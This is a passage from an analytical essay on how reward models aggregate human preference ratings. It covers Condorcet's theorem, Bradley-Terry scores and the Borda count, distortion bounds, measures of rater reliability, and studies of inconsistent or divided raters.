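- Widespread error shows that most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable.
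- Phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what one's own experience is like, is reliable, and it reveals that pleasure is good.
- Therefore we should keep the belief that pleasure is good and give up moral beliefs that rest only on unreliable processes.

Sinhababu compares recognising that pleasure is good with attending to an experience of lemon yellow and noticing that it is bright. He concludes that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a view called hedonism. His account would also meet Harman's challenge for this one belief, because if goodness is a quality of the experience, it can help cause the belief that the experience is good.

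The step from error to unreliability is plausible but rather coarse. If one of the two answers is better, a 60–40 split means that at most 60 of the 100 raters are right. If all their splits were like this, the average rater would be right at most 60 per cent of the time, though pooling their judgements might still yield something useful. But accuracy can vary by topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that almost everyone accepts that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. People's moral sense may be poor on abortion but good on cruelty, just as a thermometer that fails above 40 degrees may be accurate below that. Sinhababu could answer that we need an independent check before trusting our moral sense on any topic.

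Introspection may also reveal less than Sinhababu needs. I can tell by introspection that an experience is pleasant and that I want it to continue, but whether it is good seems to be a further question, as Moore would have said. Sinhababu can reply that pleasantness and goodness might be the same thing, as water and H2O are. But chemists did not discover what water is by attending to its taste, and introspection may likewise be unable to show that pleasantness is goodness.

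People disagree about pleasure too. Many think that a torturer's enjoyment makes his act worse. A hedonist can say that this judgement comes from anger at the torturer, and that anger is an unreliable guide. A critic can just as easily say that people judge pleasure good because they want it. Even if introspection does show that pleasure is good, losing our reasons to believe in other goods does not show that there are none.

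If Sinhababu is right, candour and comfort matter only through their effects on pleasure and suffering, and a trial with patients could do much to settle how much weight each should get. Raters could not settle this by introspection, because most of that pleasure and suffering would be felt by patients and their families. A rater who believes that sick people have a right to the truth would have to give up that belief or show that it has a better source than the moral beliefs Sinhababu rejects.

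### Three explanations of a preference for A

Researchers can investigate ratings more directly than Harman could investigate the thought about the cat, because they can rewrite the answers and choose the raters. Suppose A is both franker and longer than B. The 60 votes might then be due to A's merit, the raters' attitudes to frankness, or a habit of choosing the longer answer.

Length is the easiest factor to test. Researchers can write a short and a long version of each answer with the same information and tone, and show each pairing to a fresh group of raters. If length alone explains the result, the share choosing A should fall from 60 per cent to about 50 when both answers are short, and to about 40 when A is short and B is long. If length makes no difference, the share should stay near 60 throughout. A result in between would mean that length explains part of the preference. Researchers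 should also vary which answer appears first on the screen. Asking raters for their reasons can't replace this test, since they may not notice that length influenced them.

To test whether raters' attitudes affect their choices, researchers could ask them, before they see any answers, how much they value candour from doctors. Suppose half value it highly, and 80 per cent of that half choose A, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, which gives the original 60 per cent overall. If the gap remains when the answers are equally long, attitudes to candour probably explain much of the split. Measuring these attitudes months earlier, in an unrelated survey, would be better still, so that raters do not adjust their votes to match what they have just said.

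Researchers can test whether merit explains raters' votes once someone states a standard for merit. For example, a good answer might be one whose odds readers can repeat correctly. Researchers can then write a version of A that is equally frank and long but gives the odds in a confusing form. If raters stop choosing A when they see this version, and their choices follow readers' recall across many other pairs, merit by this standard helps to explain the votes. If they keep choosing A even though readers can no longer repeat the odds, this kind of merit explains little. Raters' attitudes also matter, because a rater has to care about clear odds before clarity can affect the vote.

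When nobody has stated a standard, the tests cannot show whether an answer's being better explains the votes. Two hypotheses can share the premises that A is franker and that most raters like frankness, but differ on whether frankness makes the answer better. Both predict the same votes for every length, screen order and group of raters. Researchers cannot write a version of A that differs only in no longer being better, because answers that are alike in every other respect are equally good. The votes are therefore not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

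The 40 votes for B do not separate the hypotheses either. Attitudes explain the votes on both sides, and a realist can appeal to them too, by saying that most raters' attitudes fit the value of frankness and the others' do not. This predicts the same 60–40 split, so the first hypothesis can account for the votes for B even though A's merit could explain only the votes for A.

For the votes to count as evidence that frankness is good, the realist needs some reason to think that raters came to like it because it is good. Their experience might provide one. Suppose nurses who at first preferred gentle answers came to prefer frank ones after seeing how patients got on. This change would show that their attitudes respond to outcomes. It would support the claim that frankness is better if the outcomes that moved them, such as realistic plans, matter more than the calm some patients lost. A trial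 with patients might not settle whether they do.

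## How preference training turns many judgements into one score

Even if one rater's choice is poor evidence about which answer is better, the choices of a hundred raters might be good evidence. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. He considered a group voting between two options, only one of them correct, and assumed that the voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he concluded that a larger group is more likely to reach the correct decision and that its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. For example, if 101 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

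### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

By the same arithmetic, if each of the 101 judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. A 60–40 split in favour of A could therefore arise because A is better and raters are usually right, or because B is better and they are usually wrong. A developer needs some reason other than the votes to think the raters are competent.

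Independence is also doubtful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call violations of it notorious, and using premises they find easier to defend, they reach the weaker conclusion that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Suppose, for example, that the more fluent answer is also the better one on 80 per cent of questions. Each rater picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time on those questions, but only 20 per cent of the time on the rest, where fluency misleads them. Each rater is then right 60 per cent of the time overall. A very large group would be right on 80 per cent of questions, but adding more raters wouldn't raise that figure, because most of them would make the same mistake on the other 20 per cent.

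The most important premise here is that one answer is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. It holds in a criminal trial, where the defendant either committed the crime or did not. But if relativists are correct that both sides of a 60–40 split can be right, the majority is no more right than the minority. Because the theorem assumes that there is a single correct answer, it can't be used to show that one exists.

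Developers rarely state this assumption, but standard reward model training comes close to making it. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this training treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth.

### Fitting a score to choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

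P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

The developer fits the scores by minimising the sum of a penalty for each recorded choice. The penalty is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. It is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when the chosen answer scores much lower. For 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the total penalty is 69.3 if the scores are equal and 71.3 if A is ahead by 1. The minimum is 67.3, when A is ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, where the formula gives A a 60 per cent probability of being chosen.

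A reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the text of the question and the answer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons.

Many developers train on the majority label instead of the individual votes. The data then record unanimous agreement on A, so the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens. Even if the developer keeps the votes, the next stage of training can magnify a small gap. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, reinforcement learning multiplies the system's original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(t × gap). The developer sets t by deciding how far the system may drift from its earlier behaviour. If the system originally gave A and B equally often and the gap is 0.41, it will give A 60 per cent of the time when t is 1, 88 per cent when t is 5, and 98 per cent when t is 10.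 A fairly even division among raters can thus produce a system that almost always gives the majority's answer.

### Two groups of raters with the same score

Suppose two large groups of raters compare A with B. In the wavering group, every rater has a 60 per cent chance of picking A each time. In the divided group, 60 per cent always pick A and 40 per cent always pick B.

If the developer asks each rater once, a randomly chosen rater picks A with probability 0.6 in either group, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for both. Asking a million more raters once each would estimate the gap more precisely but would not show which group they came from.

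Asking the same raters twice would help distinguish a wavering group from a divided one. A wavering rater gives the same answer both times with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whereas a rater in the divided group always does. Ten wavering raters would all repeat their first choice only about once in 690 attempts, so seeing all ten do so is strong evidence that the group is not wavering. This assumes that the raters judge afresh rather than remember their first answer. Real raters may not fit either description exactly, and some waver a good deal, as did the PRISM rater who gave one greeting three very different scores.

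This difference affects what the developer should do. A system that always answers like A gives everyone in the wavering group the answer they would usually choose, but it gives 40 per cent of the divided group an answer they would reject every time. The second round of ratings does not show why they would reject it, since their consistent choice could reflect a repeated mistake rather than a value.

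Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for strength of preference. With one comparison per rater, researchers cannot tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

### How a third answer can reverse a majority

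The answer that most raters prefer gets the higher score when there are only two answers, but not always when there are three. Let C be an answer that offers comfort and gives the odds only if the patient asks again. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C because they value candour, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A because they want the patient comforted first. Raters then prefer A to both B and C by 60 to 40, and they unanimously prefer B to C.

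Suppose the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and fits one score to each answer. If we set C's score to 0, A gets about 1.24 and B about 1.55. B scores highest even though most raters prefer A to B.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

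The scores are wrong about all three pairs because no set of scores fits them all. Every rater prefers B to C, which pushes B's score far above C's. A's score doesn't rise with B's because only a modest majority prefers A to C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this follows a general rule. If the developer samples all pairs equally, has unlimited data and lets each answer have its own score, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. This count, originally a voting method, is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. Out of 100 raters, 60 prefer A to B and 60 prefer A to C, so A's average is 60%. B gets 40 wins against A and 100 against C, an average of 70%, and C averages only 20%, so B ranks first.

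The table also shows why the rule holds. If the fitted scores predicted fewer wins for B than it has, the developer could reduce the penalty by raising B's score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted total must therefore equal its real one. For example, B's predicted 58 wins against A and 82 against C add up to its real total of 140. The formula also predicts more wins for an answer with a higher score, so the scores and the totals must rank the answers in the same order.

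### Whether the reversal is a mistake

Most raters rank A first, so A beats each of the other answers in a one-to-one comparison. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many think a good rule should choose it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which five people rank three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

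On the other hand, B is nobody's last choice, while 40 per cent of raters like A least. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrower majority strongly supports. Critics have long complained that this rewards blandness, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that it may be one reason some AI systems feel like "the safe average". If one answer has to serve every seriously ill patient, I think the case for B is fairly good. But it rests on a judgement about how to treat people who disagree, which the raters did not make when they compared pairs of answers.

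Some researchers doubt the problem is serious in practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it violates most basic principles of voting theory, and argue that it respects majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of these assumptions is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. That is true of some datasets, but not of one where groups of 60 and 40 raters judged the same pair. Equal numbers of comparisons do not remove the problem either, as the example shows and as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found in a more general setting.

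### Scores that depend on what the developer asked

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the example, B gets the top score when all pairs are equally common. If the developer instead collects more than twice as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, A gets the top score, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

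Near-copies have a similar effect. Language models produce many answers that differ only in wording, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding such copies can change the fitted scores. Suppose the system generates three paraphrases of B, and raters split evenly between them and the original. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average. B now wins 40 per cent against A, 50 per cent against each paraphrase and 100 per cent against C, so its average is 58 per cent and it falls below A. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

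Raters could also influence the scores by misreporting their preferences, a weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues emphasise. If 21 of the 60 raters who favour A falsely said that they preferred C to B, B's total would fall from 140 wins to 119, just below A's. Most paid raters have no reason to do this and don't know how others are voting, but organised groups of users who rate a public system might misreport.

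Majority preferences sometimes do not form a ranking. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats cycles like this as preferences that no reward model can represent. If each pair is compared equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. A developer who looked only at the scores would think the raters were indifferent.

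A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains the system, without fitting scores, to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the cycle, the mix is a third of each answer. In the case where 60 per cent rank A first, the method gives A every time, because A beats both other answers. This restores the majority's choice, but the 40 per cent who like A least always get A.

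### Strength of preference

A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

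One natural remedy is to choose the answer with the highest average utility, where utility is how much an answer is worth to a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always find this answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility is lost as a result. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

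A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19 people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 81 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Let β be 4.6, so that someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the worse one 1 per cent of the time. The 19 choose A almost every time. The 81 barely care, and choose A about 39 per cent of the time. The expected vote is about 50–50, although A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is only 0.08. If everyone's values for A and B were swapped, the vote would still be about 50–50, so the votes can't show which answer is worth more on average.

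Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With β at 4.6, this is about 2.34, which Nash learning achieves. RLHF does worse because it fits the utilities of what they call a "mythical user" to choices made by many different people. If training may change the system's earlier behaviour without limit, their upper bound for RLHF is the square of the same expression, or about 5.5. If the developer limits the change, as is usual, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

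These are worst cases, and some are contrived. One proof uses an answer that appears in nearly all the comparisons but that the system can hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in a more common setup, where the compared answers come from the system the developer is training. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI systems by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous answers. The top-ranked system could, in principle, be much less useful on average than one below it.

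In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) later reduced the loss by letting the answer depend on the groups a user belongs to. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method cannot improve on the general bound when group membership gives no information about what people want.

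All these results take average utility as the goal, which is also a value judgement. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but under Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, the first answer scores 4 and the second scores 3 for two people, one from each half. Rawls's objection to Lewis also applies here, because some people may lose a lot even when the average is high. With better measurements of how strongly raters feel, a developer could work out which answer is best under each rule, but not which rule to use.

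### What the score measures

At its best, a fitted score measures how often raters from a particular pool, answering a particular question, choose an answer over the alternatives the developer showed them. This is useful, but a higher score does not show that most raters prefer an answer, since B can outscore A even when most raters prefer A. It also does not show that the answer is better, because the same score can come from raters who waver, raters who disagree with each other, or raters who were answering different questions.

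Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a dataset whose raters had followed two different sets of instructions. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them with prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful responses. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 per cent for the combined model. The combined model had merged the two standards into a compromise that was in neither set of instructions, and this could not be seen from its scores.

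The defence of a single score is that many disagreements come from raters' mistakes rather than their values. Suppose one answer gives the wrong dose of a drug and each rater has a 10 per cent chance of missing the error. The votes will split about 90 to 10, the correct answer will score about 2.2 points higher, and the system will be right to ignore the minority. Condorcet's premises hold fairly well here, and a majority of just three independent raters would choose correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Even Ghafouri and colleagues accept pooling in clear cases like this.

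Siththaranjan and colleagues also state when a single score works. The value each rater places on an answer can be written as the average value plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by average value, except under some unusual distributions. This holds even when the deviations are large, and whether they come from moods, slips or differences between people.

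The condition is plausible for the drug dose but less so for A and B. Frankness about death pleases some readers and distresses others, while a gentler answer may get a mild response from nearly everyone, so the deviations for A would be larger. The single score is then no longer guaranteed to follow the average. To rely on the guarantee, a developer has to find out whether the 40 are making random errors, which takes more than one rating from each of them.

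## Telling differences in values from error and misunderstanding

A second rating from each of the 40 would show whether they still prefer B, but not why. Raters may disagree about A and B for at least six reasons, and a developer needs a different test for each.

| Reason | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater who prefers A clicks on B | Ask again, and include pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong |
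| No opinion | A rater has no view on how to give bad news, and clicks on A to get to the next pair | Ask again in a later session, and offer "no preference" as an option |
| Preference formed on the spot | A rater picks A when the odds read "30 per cent survive" and B when they read "70 per cent die" | Repeat the pair in equivalent wording and in the other screen order |
| Different reading of the question | One rater takes "more helpful" to mean more informative, and another takes it to mean more comforting | Ask raters to put the question in their own words, or replace "helpful" with a narrower word |
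| Different factual belief | One rater expects patients who read A to give up treatment, and another does not | Ask for predictions, then supply evidence and ask for a new choice |
| Different values | Two raters expect A to bring the same better plans and the same lost sleep, but weigh them differently | See whether the difference survives the other tests and fits what each rater values elsewhere |

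Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, their survey of research on labelling online comments as toxic. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it does not. They want developers to remove reducible disagreement and keep irreducible disagreement, which comes from differing beliefs and opinions, but they admit that the two are hard to separate. This is partly because developers see only the disagreement that remains after raters have had a particular amount of context and time.

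### Consistency and agreement

Test-retest consistency is how often a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Inter-rater reliability is how much different raters agree on the same items, beyond what chance would produce. Developers can usually calculate only inter-rater reliability because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, raters for the most widely used preference datasets rarely see the same output twice.

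Even a retest can be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B twice, favour A by 60 to 40 both times, and 82 of them repeat their choice. One explanation is that every rater has a settled preference but clicks on the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In that case, about 62.5 per cent really prefer A. Another is that 36 raters have no opinion and choose at random, so 18 of them change their answer, while the other 64 never make a mistake. In that case, only 42 raters prefer A and 22 prefer B. Further rounds would help to distinguish the two explanations. Under the first, occasional changes would be spread among all the raters, while under the second, only the raters with no opinion would keep changing their answers.

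Measures of reliability have to allow for chance. If two raters each pick the franker answer in 90 of 100 pairs, but choose those 90 at random, they will still agree on about 82 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As James explains in *Counting on Consensus* (2026), it works for labels or scores, for any number of raters, and for data with gaps. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters disagree on 20 per cent of a large number of pairs. If between them they pick the franker answer half the time, chance would produce 50 per cent disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If they pick it 90 per cent of the time, chance would produce only 18 per cent, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.18 = −0.11, although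 the raters disagree exactly as often.

A negative alpha therefore means that raters disagree more than expected by chance. They may be applying opposed standards. If one rater always picks the franker answer and another always picks the gentler one, alpha is −1. But a slightly negative value can also come from a small sample or lopsided labels, as in the example. James recommends reporting a confidence interval, which shows how much alpha might change with different items.

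For scores, such as marks out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers being rated rather than from differences among raters or random error. Suppose differences between answers contribute a variance of 100, differences in raters' generosity contribute 200, and random error contributes 100. The ICC for one rater's score is 100/400 = 0.25. If the researcher ignores differences in generosity and asks only whether raters' scores rise and fall together, it is 100/200 = 0.5. If generosity counts and the scores of nine raters are averaged, it is 100/(100 + 300/9) = 0.75. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which version it is. An estimate can also fall below zero when scores for the same answer differ more than scores for different answers.

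Medical researchers often count an ICC above 0.75 as strong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 among three psychiatrists who scored AI responses on mental health, and an alpha of −0.203 on one criterion.

Low reliability can mean either that raters are unsure or that they firmly disagree. Over many pairs like A and B, alpha would be close to zero for both the wavering group described earlier and the divided one, and only a retest would distinguish them. High reliability is also ambiguous, since alpha would be 1 if every rater simply chose the longer answer.

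### Answers without a settled preference

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Some respondents answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, the pattern of answers changes considerably.

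Some people form a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. People sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. They also respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent mortality rate, so the wording matters in any answer that gives a patient the odds.

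Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to sort ratings into four types, each with its own remedy:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no preference. Developers should discard it or give it little weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembled on the spot. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and improve the way they ask.
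- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. Developers should repair the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if the rater has not fully settled them. Developers can train on it.

Raters who read "helpful" differently fit this scheme awkwardly, because each has a genuine preference but by a different standard.

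Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to PRISM by looking for cases in which a rater gave the same exchange with the same AI model two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks. One rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive. Another rater gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question, probably because the rater did not read it properly on one occasion.

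The researchers assigned these labels from the content and the scores, without asking the raters what they were thinking. They counted an exchange as a non-attitude largely because nobody could plausibly care about it, so the four cases involving contested values were unlikely to get that label, and none did. They also started from inconsistent ratings, so the 25 out of 44 does not measure how often raters lack opinions. The frequency of inconsistency is also uncertain. In one of their counts, 20 per cent of closely matching PRISM pairs were at least 15 points apart, while in another, over far more pairs, the share was 55 per cent.

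Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to test whether wording affected raters' scores. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, but nobody scored a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Wording mattered much less for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, where only 5 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

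One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree with those decisions. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a security researcher might find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second came from someone studying penetration testing who wanted "detailed steps". A rater could reasonably consider the second request more dangerous. Yet the rater with the widest gap on this pair gave 93 to the cautious request and 12 to the detailed one, which is harder to defend as a judgement about substance.

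### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Removing inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips 18.6 per cent of majority harm labels, but this finding depends heavily on what "inconsistent" means. Since the dataset has no repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this variance by that of an equal number of scores drawn at random from all of the rater's scores. They took a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

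But prompts on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and favoured borderline cases. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts between 90 and 98 because the subject alarms her. Another considers what each request would help someone do, and scores the same prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both use the whole scale on other subjects, this measure makes the first rater look consistent and the second inconsistent. This may also help explain why the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average, since the scores of someone who rates every prompt on a dangerous subject near 100 can't vary much.

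In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio also varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, and raters' age, education, politics and personality predicted very little of it. So a developer could not easily identify "inconsistent people" in advance, and the ratio probably does not measure a fixed trait.

The 18.6 per cent figure may overstate the filter's effect. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 per cent matches the sum of these changes, but removing the less consistent half seems to have changed only 17 labels, or 11.3 per cent.

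Labels from panels of five raters vary on borderline prompts even when the panels are drawn from the same pool. If 55 per cent of a large pool would call a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will give it different labels about 48 per cent of the time. Averaging over repeated draws removes some of this instability, but small differences between groups of raters can still change a label. The effect would probably be smaller in a dataset with fewer borderline cases.

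The filter could remove real ambivalence. A rater who sees the force of both candour and comfort might usually choose frank answers but choose gentle ones when a patient sounds frightened. Her choices vary because she is responding to the patient's fear. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning from. If the developer discards her ratings, raters who see the force of only one side will have more influence over the label. It would be safer to ask inconsistent raters about their choices first, and to exclude only those who also fail clear-cut comparisons, such as one in which an answer gets the odds wrong.

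### Answers that change over time

*Moral Change or Noise?* describes a proper retest, though not of AI outputs. The researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of these comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people would not recognise them. The main results cover the 404 people who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

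On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. At 20 per cent, a participant would give the same answer on two occasions about 68 per cent of the time. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly balanced. Those who took longer to answer also tended to be less consistent, which is evidence against carelessness being the only cause. People may well change their answers to a hard case because they are thinking about it.

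The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. The models for the same person matched slightly less well when the sessions were further apart. About half of the 404 participants gave fairly steady answers, and over the sessions they increasingly based their decisions on whichever fact mattered most to them. They might have been learning what they cared about, but they might equally have grown tired of reading about eight facts and started to skip some. A developer should train on their later choices if they were learning, and on their earlier choices if they were tired.

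The choices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers conclude that they need people's reasons as well. Participants who completed all five sessions described how they had decided, but only at the end, when a tired person might sincerely describe a shortcut as a principle. A better check would be to give some participants a rest and then ask again. If they went back to weighing all eight facts, fatigue would be the more likely explanation.

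A two-week study of laypeople making imaginary decisions cannot show how much raters' values change over years. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rater who labels the same comment differently after a long interval may have changed their beliefs, in which case neither answer was a mistake. A rater who switches from B to A after caring for a dying parent would look unreliable in a retest, although the second answer may be better informed. Repeating a question after a few minutes would mostly reveal slips and guesses, while repeating it after six months would also reveal learning, so developers should vary the interval.

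### Asking raters to classify their own disagreements

Developers can also show raters one another's answers and ask them what they disagree about. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with annotators of Reddit comments. Three annotators for each of six languages had recorded whether a comment might be toxic and, if so, what it implied and about whom. Their agreement looked poor. A chance-corrected measure, interpreted much like alpha, averaged 0.42 for toxicity and only 0.03 for whether the comment implied a stereotype. It was −0.33 for stereotypes in Turkish, although this came from just 19 comments.

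The annotators then went back over 47 of the English comments, corrected their errors and classified the disagreements that remained. In many of these, the annotators' readings were compatible. One comment discussed religion, President Erdoğan's government and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. One annotator recorded that it described harm to Muslim Turks, and another that it described bad behaviour by Erdoğan. The comment described both, and the annotators disagreed only about which implication was the main one.

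The annotators first gave identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. When Schouten and colleagues also counted corrected errors and compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. Agreement on the implication as a whole seems to have reached only 43 per cent, because three annotators had to match on every part. In most of the remaining cases, the annotators preferred their own reading but accepted that another was legitimate. They rarely rejected a colleague's reading outright.

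These figures probably make the annotators look somewhat better than they were. The annotators judged their own work while seeing their colleagues' answers, and it is easier to call a colleague's answer compatible than wrong. All three had also already agreed that each of the 47 comments had a toxic implication to describe.

The method would still be useful for A and B. Suppose one rater prefers A because it is more informative, another prefers B because it is kinder, and each accepts the other's description. Their reasons are compatible, as the readings of the earthquake comment were, but their verdicts still conflict if both were judging which answer is better overall. Comparing their reasons would show that they agree about what the answers are like and disagree about how much each quality matters.

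### What stable answers leave open

Suppose two raters compare A and B ten times over a year, in different wordings and screen orders. One always picks A and the other always picks B. Random error or the lack of any opinion is very unlikely to explain this. But the raters may still be applying different criteria or relying on different facts, because a person can consistently misread a question or hold a false belief.

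Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews to reveal whether raters read a question differently, and a statistical check called differential item functioning. The check looks for an item on which two groups diverge even though they match on related items. For instance, two groups might agree about which answers are clear, accurate and kind, but disagree about which are "helpful". The first explanation to consider would be that they understand the word differently, although they might also understand it the same way and weigh clarity and kindness differently. Asking raters what they took "helpful" to mean would be a useful next step.

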